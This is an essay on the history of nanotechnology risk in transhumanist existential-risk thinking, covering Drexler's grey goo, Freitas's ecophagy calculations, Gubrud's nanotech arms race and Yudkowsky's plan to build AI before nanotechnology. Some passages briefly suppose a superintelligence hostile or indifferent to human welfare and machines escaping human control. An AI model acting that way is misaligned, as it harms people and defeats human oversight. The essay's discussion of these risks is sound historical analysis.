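# Nanotechnology Risk in Early Existential-Risk Thinking, and Whether It Was a Separate Strand

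## The people, the ideas and what would count as a distinct strand

From about 1986 to 2008, a small community of futurists, who met on mailing lists and around a few institutes, discussed how technologies that did not yet exist might end human life. Most were transhumanists, who held that people may and should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. Two prospects worried them more than most others. The first was molecular nanotechnology, which would build products atom by atom with molecular machines, some of which could copy themselves. The second was superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Several of the people and organisations that later worked on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) came out of this community.

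Fear of nanotechnology may have been a separate tradition, with its own arguments and people, that developed alongside the fear of AI. Or both fears may have been part of a single outlook, whose holders later shifted their attention from nanotechnology to AI. Choosing between these readings requires some knowledge of the ideas and the dates, and a decision about how different two worries must be to count as separate.

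### Assemblers and replicators

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler (1986), in *Engines of Creation*, gave molecular nanotechnology its first book-length treatment. He began with the limits of ordinary chemistry, in which chemists mix molecules in a liquid and the molecules tumble about and react wherever they happen to touch. If a chemist wants to replace exactly one of a hundred hydrogen atoms on the surface of a large, lumpy molecule, stirring in a simple chemical will seldom work, because small molecules rarely react at only one spot on a big one. Gene-synthesis machines do build long molecules to order, but only as chains, where the next piece has just one place to attach.

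In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed a programmable machine of molecular size that would hold a large molecule, bring a small reactive one up against the right spot, let the bond form and go on to the next. Cells already contain something similar, the ribosome, which follows instructions on a strand of RNA to join amino acids into a protein. Drexler took this as proof that programmable molecular machines are possible. But protein machines stop working when they dry out, freeze or get hot, so he expected engineers to use them to build a second generation from tougher materials, such as ceramic and diamond. He called the second-generation machines that would build things "assemblers".

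An assembler could make almost any stable structure, including another assembler. Anything that copies itself is a replicator, and because the copies can also copy themselves, their number can keep doubling for as long as materials and energy last. This is the basis of the grey goo scenario, in which runaway replicators consume the biosphere. Drexler wrote in his first chapter that assemblers would let people "remake our world or destroy it". But as Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he used the phrase "universal assembler" only in a section heading of his book, and wrote elsewhere in it that assemblers could not build everything that could exist.

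Governments, meanwhile, funded something different under the same name. Ordinary nanotechnology is chemistry and materials science at the scale of billionths of a metre, with products such as fine particles, coatings and thin films. It needs no machine that positions molecules under program control, and its products do not reproduce. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, put worldwide research funding in the billions of dollars and judged that little of the work fitted Drexler's vision. Mainstream researchers tried to distance themselves from Drexler, and the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley argued that non-biological assemblers are impossible. Bostrom replied that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning. But Bostrom was a leading member of the movement whose history he was writing, and the lack of a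 published refutation is weak evidence that a machine nobody had built is possible. Transhumanists believed Drexler, which is enough for a history of the fear.

### Superintelligence and the Singularity

The idea of runaway machine intelligence is older than Drexler's book. Bostrom traces its first clear statement to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and the machine that starts it "the last invention that man need ever make". In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took up the argument and predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

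Vinge called the event the Singularity. The Singularity Institute, a small American charity, used the word for the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, whether by enhancing brains, linking brains to computers or building AI. The blog post *The Singularity Institute* (2004) quotes the charity's explanation of the name, which is that models of the future break down once that future contains smarter minds, just as models of physics break down at the centre of a black hole. In the same text, the institute described itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". So as late as 2004, the organisation most closely tied to worry about AI also aimed to create superintelligence.

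The Singularity Institute hoped to reach its goal through seed AI, a program that starts out less able than a human and repeatedly improves its own design. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice on the website of Drexler's organisation, the Foresight Institute, defines seed AI as AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The notice pairs it with Friendly AI, the design of goal systems that would make such a program benevolent.

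Both ideas involve a process that feeds itself, since an assembler makes more assemblers and a clever designer makes cleverer designers. One success in one laboratory could start either process, so people would have to prepare beforehand. This similarity may be part of why the same readers took to both ideas. The dangers differ, however. Replicators don't get cleverer as they multiply, and they are dangerous because of their numbers and what they consume, whereas even a single superintelligence would be dangerous because of what it can do and what it aims at.

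### A short chronology

- 1986: Anchor Books published *Engines of Creation*. Drexler and Christine Peterson, his wife at the time, founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for nanotechnology.
- 1988 to 1992: Max More and Tom Morrow brought out the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The Extropians mailing list, largely libertarian in its early years, grew up around them at the start of the decade. By the mid-1990s, according to Bostrom, many people were meeting transhumanist views there for the first time.
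- Early 1998: Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the movement academically respectable.
- 6 February 2000: The first message went out on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and existential risk, by the reckoning of the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The letters stand for Shock Level Four. They refer to a scale, presented in the Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, of how much future technology a person can face with "calm acceptance".
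- 27 July 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky, the author of that scale, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. A note that Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, added afterwards confirms the month. The charity is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- 2002: Bostrom published "Existential Risks" in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. An existential risk, in his definition, would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.
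- By 2003: The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology was publishing on the dangers of molecular manufacturing. In June 2004 its research director, Chris Phoenix, wrote a paper with Drexler on safe manufacturing, which the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004) announced.
- 2008: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, held a conference on global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, came out the same year.

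The concern predates 2000, although most of the formal writing about risk on this list came after that year. *Engines of Creation* has a chapter on thinking machines as well as one on destructive uses of assemblers. One of its first reviewers was Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who later forecast human-level machines himself (Moravec 1986, *Book Review*, in the October issue of *Technology Review*). The *Timeline of transhumanism* places the movement's consolidation in the 1980s and the building of its institutions in the 1990s.

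In messages from the 1990s, people were already discussing the two technologies together. In *Nanotechnology*, a message from November 1996, the seventeen-year-old Yudkowsky (1996) told someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine that its "materialist Utopia" was the lesser part of the story and that technologies for enhancing intelligence were "far more powerful". Bostrom (1998) sent the Extropians mailing list draft FAQ entries on nanotechnology, superintelligence and uploading, one after another. Eleven months before the Singularity Institute existed, Yudkowsky (1999), in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, asked the same list how the Extropy and Foresight institutes had found their founders, funders and volunteers. The 2008 book's publication date also makes the connection look more recent than it was, since Yudkowsky had contributed his chapters in 2005.

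### Why one circle wanted both

Transhumanists were interested in nanotechnology for its promise well before most of them wrote about its dangers. Many were interested in cryonics, the storage of legally dead people in liquid nitrogen in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Cold stops decay, but ice crystals do massive damage to cells, and for a long time nobody could say what sort of medicine would repair it. Drexler's molecular machines, which would work inside cells, were a concrete candidate, so people who had signed up to be frozen were in effect counting on his ideas to work.

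Proposals for uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, also drew on nanotechnology. Bostrom describes scanning a brain in fine detail, perhaps by having tiny robots take it apart, then reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan, combining that with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and running the result on a powerful computer. The scan could instead be done by slicing the brain thinly and examining the slices under microscopes, so nanotechnology was helpful but not strictly necessary.

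Transhumanists in the early 2000s also expected molecular manufacturing to produce compact computers that ran at 10²¹ operations a second or more. They estimated that the human brain ran at about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷. Even by the highest estimate, one such computer would have at least ten thousand times the brain's processing power. That would remove one of the two obstacles to superintelligence, the lack of hardware, but someone would still have to write the software.

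The Transhumanist FAQ also predicts the reverse, that superintelligent systems would speed up work on nanotechnology. The FAQ is the movement's consensus document, drafted in 1998 and now in its third version on the site *What is Transhumanism?* It calls superintelligence and nanotechnology "the most crucial future technologies" and reports that the vast majority of transhumanists expected both within a hundred years. It also reports more disagreement about whether and when superintelligence would arrive than about nanotechnology, so transhumanists of that period could have seen nanotechnology as the more certain of the two.

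People with these hopes were unlikely to want the research stopped. In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called in *Wired* for giving up research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. The FAQ's contributors answered that a worldwide ban was unrealistic and might add to the danger. They preferred differential technological development, which means slowing harmful technologies and speeding up protective ones. This led to a separate debate about which of the two great technologies should come first.

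### Four tests of distinctness

The Transhumanist FAQ lists nanotechnology and AI among the gravest existential risks, along with biological warfare and nuclear war. Worries on the same list can have little else in common, so the list isn't evidence that they belong to a single tradition. It helps to consider four things separately for any candidate strand: subject, remedy, carriers and independence.

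*Subject* means the mechanism of the danger. One way to identify it is to remove the other technology and see which dangers remain. Without AI, the FAQ's entry on nanotechnology still includes the accidental release of a replicator, a terrorist who builds one on purpose and an unstable arms race between states. Without nanotechnology, the entry on AI still includes a superintelligence whose goals amount to indifference or hostility to human welfare, though it would have fewer tools. A hostile superintelligence that kills people with molecular machines is a harder case, but it belongs with AI because the superintelligence's goals are the cause and nanotechnology is the weapon.

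*Remedy* means what someone who took the danger seriously would do about it. For nanotechnology, the FAQ recommends having defensive systems that find and destroy rogue replicators in place before many powers have offensive systems. This is the idea of an active shield. For AI, it recommends promoting friendly systems once machines come near human ability. An engineer could work on either remedy for a whole career without learning anything useful for the other. But the FAQ also favors developing superintelligence first, because it could reduce the risks of nanotechnology "but not vice versa". Anyone who accepted that had one plan for both dangers, and could treat fear of nanotechnology as a reason to work on AI.

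The test of *carriers* is about who promoted the concern. Founders, staff, funding and stated purposes are better evidence than shared mailing-list subscribers, since joining a list takes almost no effort. Foresight and the Singularity Institute had different missions. Foresight set out to prepare the world for nanotechnology, while the Singularity Institute's stated purpose in its tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", as quoted in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Individuals are harder to classify. Foresight listed Yudkowsky as a Senior Associate, and Drexler, after a post at the Future of Humanity Institute, now describes himself in *About the Author* as a researcher at RAND Europe on the geopolitics of advanced AI.

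*Independence* means that a person could hold the concern about nanotechnology without the concern about AI. This is logically possible, since the arms-race argument doesn't require a machine that thinks. Whether anyone actually did so is a historical question. For the arms race, the FAQ cites the physicist Mark Gubrud, who gave a paper on nanotechnology and international security at a Foresight conference in 1997. That paper also contains one of the earliest known uses of the phrase "artificial general intelligence".

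Asteroid defence and AI safety, for example, are strands that differ on every count. An asteroid kills by impact, regardless of what computers can do. Reducing the risk begins with using telescopes to find asteroids. Astronomers and space agencies do this work, and a person can support it while believing that superintelligence is a fantasy. The FAQ discusses both risks, but it treats asteroids as a lesser risk that a detection programme could reduce at fairly small cost.

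Two dangers that the FAQ lists under AI fall near the other end: a superintelligence indifferent to people, and one that faithfully serves the few who built it. Their mechanisms differ, since only the second machine does what its owners want, and their remedies differ in part. But the same writers raised both, and both fears make sense only to someone who expects superintelligence, so most people would call them two problems in one field.

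Nanotechnology could fall anywhere between these examples, and counting the tests it passes would do little to place it. If it had its own mechanism and remedy but the same promoters as AI, it was a separate problem that one community worked on. If it had different promoters but the same mechanism, that would suggest rival groups were working on one problem. The answer may also differ between 1990 and 2005, because Foresight existed for fourteen years before the Singularity Institute was founded.

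## Technical papers on how nanotechnology could destroy humanity

Only a handful of people wrote technical papers on how nanotechnology could destroy humanity. Between 1986 and 2008, their main worry shifted from a laboratory accident to a war. Whether nanotechnology risk was a separate strand of existential-risk thinking depends on what they thought would kill people, and how.

### Drexler's replicators

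Drexler described the danger in "Engines of Destruction", a chapter of *Engines of Creation*. He expected artificial replicators to outdo living things, because engineers with assemblers could use tougher materials than those of the cell and reach designs that evolution could not reach in small steps. Solar-powered replicators no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants. Tough artificial "bacteria" that ate anything could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Drexler explained that such replicators needn't be grey or gooey, but were called "grey goo" to emphasize that they could win the evolutionary contest without being valuable, and might be less inspiring than crabgrass.

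Drexler calculated that speed in an earlier chapter, in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints. He added up the parts of a simple replicator and got fewer than 150 million atoms. He then assumed a billion, to leave a wide margin for error, and a working speed of a million atoms a second. At that speed, a replicator copies itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is close to how fast a bacterium reproduces in good conditions. In ten hours the population doubles 36 times, so one replicator becomes 2³⁶, or about 69 billion.

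Those 69 billion machines would be hard to see. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so the whole population would come to a little over a milligram. With that starting mass, the later totals are:

| Time | Doublings | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours 20 minutes | 66 | 1.5 tonnes |
| 38 hours 20 minutes | 138 | More than the Earth |

In Drexler's own version, the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and as much as the Earth in less than two, if they didn't run out of chemicals first. They would run out long before then, and the limited supply of energy alone would also stop the growth. Drexler later estimated that building a kilogram of such machinery would use about 100 megajoules, roughly twice the heat from burning a kilogram of petrol. At that rate, all the sunlight that reaches the Earth could keep a population doubling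 every thousand seconds only until it weighed a little under two billion tonnes, which would take about 27 hours. After that, the replicators could add only a fixed amount each second, and they would need about a hundred million years of sunlight to match the mass of the Earth.

Raw materials also limit replication, because a replicator needs its elements in fixed proportions and can copy itself only as fast as it obtains the scarcest one. Transport is a further limit, because replicators in the middle of a swarm have already consumed everything near them and only those at the edge can keep copying. A wind of ten metres a second moves that edge only ten kilometres in one doubling time. Replicators therefore couldn't consume the whole planet. Life on Earth would be easier to consume, since it weighs only about a billionth as much as the planet and contains its own fuel.

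Drexler thought engineers could guard against accidents by making replicators depend on a substance that nature doesn't supply, or by doing risky experiments inside a sealed, thumb-sized laboratory that would destroy its contents if anyone broke it open. Neither precaution would restrain a government that wanted replicators as weapons. A bomb can only blast things, Drexler wrote, but governments could use nanomachines and AI to "infiltrate, seize, change, and govern a territory or a world". He argued that rulers had always needed people as workers and soldiers, but once machines did that work, a government could get rid of its people.

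AI therefore features heavily in the chapter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) quotes Drexler's line that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines pose basic threats to people", and Drexler went on to say that machines seemed likely to surpass people within a few decades. He gave replicators a size, a copying speed and a way of killing, but he was less specific about thinking machines and often described AI as something that rulers own and use. So nanotechnology already had its own mechanism of harm in 1986, even though the chapter presents the two dangers as a pair.

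### Freitas and the heat limit

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) made what he described as the first attempt to quantify the environmental risks. Freitas, who worked at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas, preferred the term "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment, to "gray goo". He cited Bill Joy's essay in *Wired*, which had just come out, as a reason for doing the calculations.

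Freitas argued that living things would be good raw material for replicators because they supply both carbon and energy. Carbon makes up about 23 per cent of the weight of a human body but only 0.03 per cent of the Earth's crust, and ordinary rock contains almost no usable fuel. He estimated the total mass of life at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and the size of the smallest replicator that could digest it at about 70 million atoms, with a copying time of perhaps 100 seconds. If nothing else limited it, one such machine and its copies could convert the biosphere in 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

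Freitas then looked for limits on how fast the replicators could spread. Replicators that drift on the wind from a single release point would need about a month to cover the globe, but that limit applies mostly to accidents. Somebody who scattered replicators from aircraft at ten thousand evenly spaced sites would cut the time to six hours, and a million sites would cut it to 40 minutes. Shortages of some elements would help only a little. The published designs for diamond-like machines contain far more sulphur than living things or rocks do, and the shortage could slow copying by a factor of up to 41, but a designer could choose a recipe that uses less of the scarce elements.

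Heat is the limit that matters most in the paper. Freitas took the waste heat of the last doubling, when the population is largest, as 100 megajoules for each kilogram of the biosphere, or 5 × 10²³ joules in all. The Earth gets rid of extra heat by radiating it into space, and the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. In Freitas's simplified model, sunlight alone keeps the surface at 281 kelvin, or 8 °C. Radiating 6 per cent more power takes a rise of about 4 degrees. Six per cent of the incoming sunlight is about 10¹⁶ watts, and at that rate the replicators would need 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 19 months, to shed their heat. This is where his headline figure comes from: ecophagy that warms the Earth by 4 °C takes about 20 months. (By a rule of thumb in the same paper, the whole heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long as the last doubling, so 20 months may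 even be too short.)

Replicators in more of a hurry would run hotter:

| Average surface temperature | Shortest last doubling at 100 megajoules per kilogram | At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (4 degrees of warming) | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined would leave time for early detection. Replicators that spread quickly would give off heat that satellites would detect long before temperatures reached 100 °C. At that point living things boil, and the replicators lose the watery chemistry they might need to digest them. At higher temperatures their food burns. Replicators slow enough to escape thermal monitoring would need many years, and inspectors could still find them by sampling soil and water. They would also have to destroy between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's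 biomass each year just to outpace regrowth.

The right-hand column of the table is its weak point. Drexler had argued that nearly reversible chemistry might cut the energy cost to 0.1 megajoules, a thousandth of the figure Freitas used. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that could do this, and that early machines were unlikely to be much more efficient than enzymes, which evolution has been improving for billions of years. That is reasonable, but it means the 20-month estimate applies only to early replicators, and those built by a mature industry might be much faster.

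Detecting an attack would also not be enough to stop it. In Freitas's "gray dust" scenario, airborne replicators feed on carbon dioxide and sunlight until they darken the sky. Starting from one machine, they would block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2.0 days, so instruments would notice the dimming only about three and a half hours before complete darkness. Freitas's remedy was a fleet of non-replicating nanorobots carrying nets finer than the dust. Each of a million sites, about one per town, would launch 88 kilograms of them, and the fleet would take about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once. He argued that it would still succeed, since the dust can't keep doubling after it has used up the light. But defenders would need to have built the fleet beforehand, with nanotechnology as good as the attacker's.

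Freitas thought an omnivorous replicator was "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", because designing one would take long, deliberate work. His hardest case is therefore an attack in two phases. The replicators first multiply quietly until they reach a critical number, then stop copying and only destroy. While they multiply, defenders have three advantages: they can stockpile machines in advance, their machines needn't spend effort on copying, and breaking a complicated device takes less than building one. Once the destruction starts, only the stockpile remains a full advantage. Freitas imagined monitoring robots visiting each plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year to catch every infestation early. This would take 10²¹ robots, which would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and draw about 10 gigawatts.

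Freitas's policy advice was more modest. He asked for an immediate international moratorium on building autonomous foraging replicators in non-biological hardware, with software simulations exempt. He also wanted satellites to monitor the Earth's surface continuously in infrared for unexplained hot spots, and a long research programme on defences, beginning with simulated attacks. The following month, Finney (2000) posted a message, *Freitas on Gray Goo*, that thanked Freitas for "hard numbers in a debate which has too often been about generalities" and then raised several concerns about the paper.

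### Factories instead of free-living machines

Freitas examined how fast replicators could consume the biosphere. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), Phoenix and Drexler questioned why anyone would build such a replicator and argued that molecular manufacturing does not need machines that copy themselves in the wild.

The alternative was the nanofactory, a machine about the size of a desktop appliance. A single nanoscale fabricator cannot make anything big enough to hold, so Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, proposed fixing a great many of them in place, side by side. Each makes a tiny block, and other machinery joins the blocks into larger and larger ones until the product is finished. In the letters that Baum published, Drexler compared the arrangement to an ordinary factory, with computers for control, conveyors for transport and no "swarms of roaming, replicating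 nanobots".

A fabricator inside such a factory gets its power, instructions and purified chemicals from outside, so it stops working if someone removes it. The factory as a whole can still make another factory, which Phoenix thought his own design should be able to do, so production can grow exponentially. But someone has to plug in and supply each new factory.

Phoenix's Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed five capabilities that a designer would have to fit into one microscopic package to make grey goo. The machine would need a way to move, a shell to keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light, its complete blueprints with a computer to read them, a metabolism to break down whatever it came across into feedstock, and a fabricator to turn the feedstock into a copy. A nanofactory needs only the fabricator at microscopic size, and a manufacturer gains nothing by adding the other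 capabilities. Phoenix and Drexler therefore thought it very unlikely that anyone would produce grey goo by mistake, and they wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling it.

This argument is good for accidents but weaker for malice, because somebody who wanted a runaway replicator would have a motive that no manufacturer has. In the publisher's announcement, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler still called such replicators possible under the laws of physics. His main complaint, in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), was that talk of goo had drawn people away from serious issues, including strategic competition. He called the scenario "an obsolete distraction". Newspapers had trouble with this position. One reported that he now saw nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, that he saw a far more serious danger in powerful weapons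 that don't replicate.

### Gubrud's arms race

The physicist Mark Gubrud had already analyzed the danger of such weapons in his 1997 Foresight paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He gave little weight to exotic devices such as germs that kill people with particular genes, because he thought they would be useless against an enemy whose machines did the fighting. He worried instead about how quickly ordinary weapons could accumulate.

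Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories would make both arms races and crises unstable, even between rivals of about equal strength with no particular quarrel. He borrowed these two kinds of instability from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if surging ahead brings a real advantage, and a crisis is unstable if striking first does, because nobody then dares to wait.

For the arms race, Gubrud assumed that production machinery could copy itself in perhaps fifteen minutes. A country could then expand its factories to the limit of its raw materials within hours and switch them to making weapons, and the entire build-up might take a day. A country that started an hour late would be four doublings behind and outnumbered sixteen to one, and Gubrud thought a lead of only a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike. So each government would have to begin as soon as it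 suspected that the other had begun, and the weaker one would be tempted to begin early and in secret.

That advantage is brief, though. If both sides reach the limit of their resources within a day, the late starter catches up unless its rival attacks in the meantime. Gubrud accepted that the race would slow down at that point, but he argued that the reward for striking first would keep growing as the arsenals grew. Both sides' machines would fill the oceans and the space near the Earth, mixed together at close range. As their numbers increased, enemies would be closer together and a strike would take less time. The attacker could order all its machines to fire at the same instant, while the victim's could reply only after a warning had reached them, at the speed of light or slower.

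Gubrud was less sure whether nuclear weapons would still deter everyone. He thought nanotechnology could weaken the deterrent by providing deep shelters for whole populations, huge numbers of interceptors, and insect-sized saboteurs to disable missiles in their silos. It could also produce nuclear warheads by the million. He expected several countries to acquire the technology at about the same time, so none would have the overwhelming lead needed to make a disarming attack safe. But each would fear that another had such a lead, and he considered that fear the most compelling reason to expect a race.

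Gubrud proposed political remedies: a treaty against weapons in space and against targeting objects in orbit, inspections intrusive enough to show that nobody was preparing a mass build-up, early agreement on who owns the resources of the sea and of space, and eventually a single international security system. Freitas started from the same doubling curve but proposed infrared satellites, so his advice was meant for quite different officials.

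Gubrud expected local production to replace much of the trade that might once have given governments a reason to keep the peace. Mike Treder, who ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology with Phoenix, developed the point in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank. He argued that countries that can make everything they need have less reason to stay on good terms with their neighbours, and that the same factories let them design, test and stockpile weapons cheaply.

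Phoenix and Treder brought these worries together in their chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. They discussed six dangers, in this order: global war, economic and social disruption, destructive global governance, radically enhanced intelligences, environmental degradation and ecophagy. Drexler had already written about conquest in 1986, so the main change was that accidental ecophagy, the scenario that made the field famous, had become a minor item on its own specialists' list.

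### Could anyone build it?

All of this assumes that molecular manufacturing is possible. The chemist Smalley denied that it is in his 2001 *Scientific American* article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, whose subheading gives "never" as the answer to how soon Drexler's robots will arrive.

Smalley's two objections are known as the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. He argued that to control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to control every atom near the reaction site, and would need a finger for each. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger would not come off when the machine tried to put it down.

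Two years later the men debated the question in four letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, with an introduction by Baum. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together, and the atoms inside a molecule stay attached to their neighbours without help. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry this way without fingers.

Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes, which, as far as anyone knows, work only in water. He pointed out that biology, for all its variety, cannot make steel, copper or crystalline silicon. He argued that a replicator that used enzymes would have many weaknesses, and one that worked without water would require undiscovered chemistry. Drexler replied that controlling the position of molecules can replace the role of water. If conveyors and arms bring the right molecules together at the right angle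 and keep the wrong ones apart, they prevent most side reactions. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want, and that he had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley had refuted a machine Drexler didn't propose. The argument about the short list of reactions was harder to settle, because only experiments could show how many reactions work this way, and Drexler had mainly calculations. Both men also had stakes outside chemistry. Smalley thought that frightening stories endangered public support for nanotechnology, and he ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children". Drexler thought that a country which wrongly believed the technology impossible would leave itself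 disarmed.

Later experiments have partly supported each side. In 2003, physicists at Osaka University used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and press another into the gap by mechanical force, showing that the "sticky fingers" problem does not always stop a tool from releasing an atom. In 2013, chemists at the University of Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a track, picks up amino acids in order and joins them, though each bond takes hours. Between these two results, in 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient molecular manufacturing might become.

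At the end of 2026, nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory, and researchers have carried out only a few reactions by mechanical positioning. The chemistry that flourishes is closer to what Smalley had in mind. The 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the makers of metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals with atomically exact structures that assemble themselves from their ingredients. The development that most favors Drexler's view is probably protein design, which earned David Baker a share of the 2024 prize, because Drexler expected the first molecular machines to be made of protein. The closest present counterpart to his tough artificial bacteria is also biological. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of all known life, so that immune systems and predators might fail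 to stop them.

### A danger without a machine mind

The test of subject is whether a danger remains without AI. Freitas's replicators pass it easily, because each carries a computer just good enough to run its program, has no aims and kills by eating. The same is true of the gray dust.

The arms race is a less clear case. It needs governments that distrust one another and factories that copy themselves, but people could give all the orders. Gubrud brought in AI to automate production completely, and he thought that AI alone might lead to essentially the same dilemmas even if assemblers proved impossible, because a fully automated industry can also reproduce itself, only more slowly. The arms race he described therefore depends on fast, self-expanding production, which either nanotechnology or AI could provide. In this part of his argument, AI is a tool that runs mines, flies aircraft and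 plans battles for whichever state owns it. He also discussed machines that escape human control, but he found a technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself" even more frightening.

Of the six dangers that Phoenix and Treder listed, only radically enhanced intelligences requires superhuman intelligence. Smalley's objection divides the dangers in much the same way. If he was right about chemistry, his objection rules out grey goo and an arms build-up that takes a single day, but not the danger from a hostile superintelligence.

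## Strategy papers on which technology should come first

Between 1999 and 2003, Yudkowsky and Bostrom each argued that the best protection against molecular nanotechnology was to build a superintelligent AI before anyone built an assembler.

### The race in *The Plan to Singularity*

Yudkowsky argued in *The Plan to Singularity*, written in 1999 and revised in 2000, that AI should come before nanotechnology. He considered AI the best route to the Singularity and nanotechnology the most likely cause of human extinction. People would win by creating an AI, but "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." He defined failure as any event that sterilizes the Earth and kills all intelligent life in the solar system, since nobody would then remain to bring about a Singularity.

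The plan depended on when each technology would arrive. Yudkowsky estimated this by assuming that work continued at its current pace and that none of the other technologies arrived first. For nanotechnology, he started from a forecast of 2015, which *Wired* had attributed to Drexler in 1995, and moved it forward to 2010 or earlier after reports of technical breakthroughs and large investments. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040, so nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI unless somebody intervened. He wanted to finish a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He thought these dates were probably the deadline for AI, not the most likely dates for its arrival.

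Yudkowsky thought AI could make up the ten years because it was easy to invest in and speed up, whereas uploading was too far behind. Volunteers would write the core of the AI as open-source software. Companies would adopt it as a programming aid, at first for finding bugs, and an industry would grow up around it, as one had around Linux. The Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, would eventually pay for the seed AI and the supercomputer to run it. He guessed that $100,000 would get the work started and that $300,000 would keep it going for three years.

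Yudkowsky's evidence for the nanotechnology deadline was weak. Bostrom later judged that little nanotechnology research money went to anything like Drexler's machines, so announcements of large investments were a poor sign that assemblers were near. Yudkowsky also admitted that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, or of what people could do with it at each stage. For the claim that it would quickly lead to war, he relied on other people's arguments, including Gubrud's paper on arms races and a discussion of nanowar on the Extropians list. He accepted the nanotechnology specialists' view of the danger but proposed AI as the response, rather than the treaties and inspections Gubrud had proposed.

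The race also lowered Yudkowsky's standards for AI. He expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world without intervention, so he wrote of the kind of Singularity, "I don't think we can afford to be picky." Some transhumanists would have preferred a Singularity that began with uploaded humans. He replied that if they tried to sabotage AI projects, the infighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely.

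### If nanotechnology won the race

Yudkowsky gave a fallback plan in a part of *The Plan to Singularity* headed "If nanotech comes first". He thought grey goo could kill everyone but that nanowar was far more likely and far more deadly. His first priority was to keep some people alive, probably in survival stations in space. A station would have to support life indefinitely, hold enough people to grow into a reasonably large society, be ready before the military had nanotechnology, and stay out of the line of fire. Nobody could build one in 1999, so he suggested designing as much as possible in advance, perhaps starting by funding a single paper on what a station would need.

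Yudkowsky had more confidence in a seed AI that programmers would design in advance but not run until nanotechnology produced vastly faster computers. The program could then make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities, much as the chess computer Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov by examining far more moves. He called this plan "the single most effective strategy" for dealing with nanotechnology. He expected fast computers to be one of nanotechnology's first products, so superintelligence might follow almost at once. He also hoped that Zyvex, the company where Freitas worked, would let fellow transhumanists use such computers.

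As a fallback, doctors might attach tiny devices to somebody's neurons to make that person clever enough to write the AI program. But Yudkowsky saw that machines able to work safely inside a living brain would be much harder to make than weapons for use in the open air, so the weapons would probably come first. He also considered a nuclear war set off by the mere prospect of nanotechnology. He thought it would probably leave survivors, perhaps in Australia, and set civilization back ten to fifty years, after which the same race would begin again. He suggested storing knowledge about AI somewhere that would survive the war, to give AI a better chance the second time.

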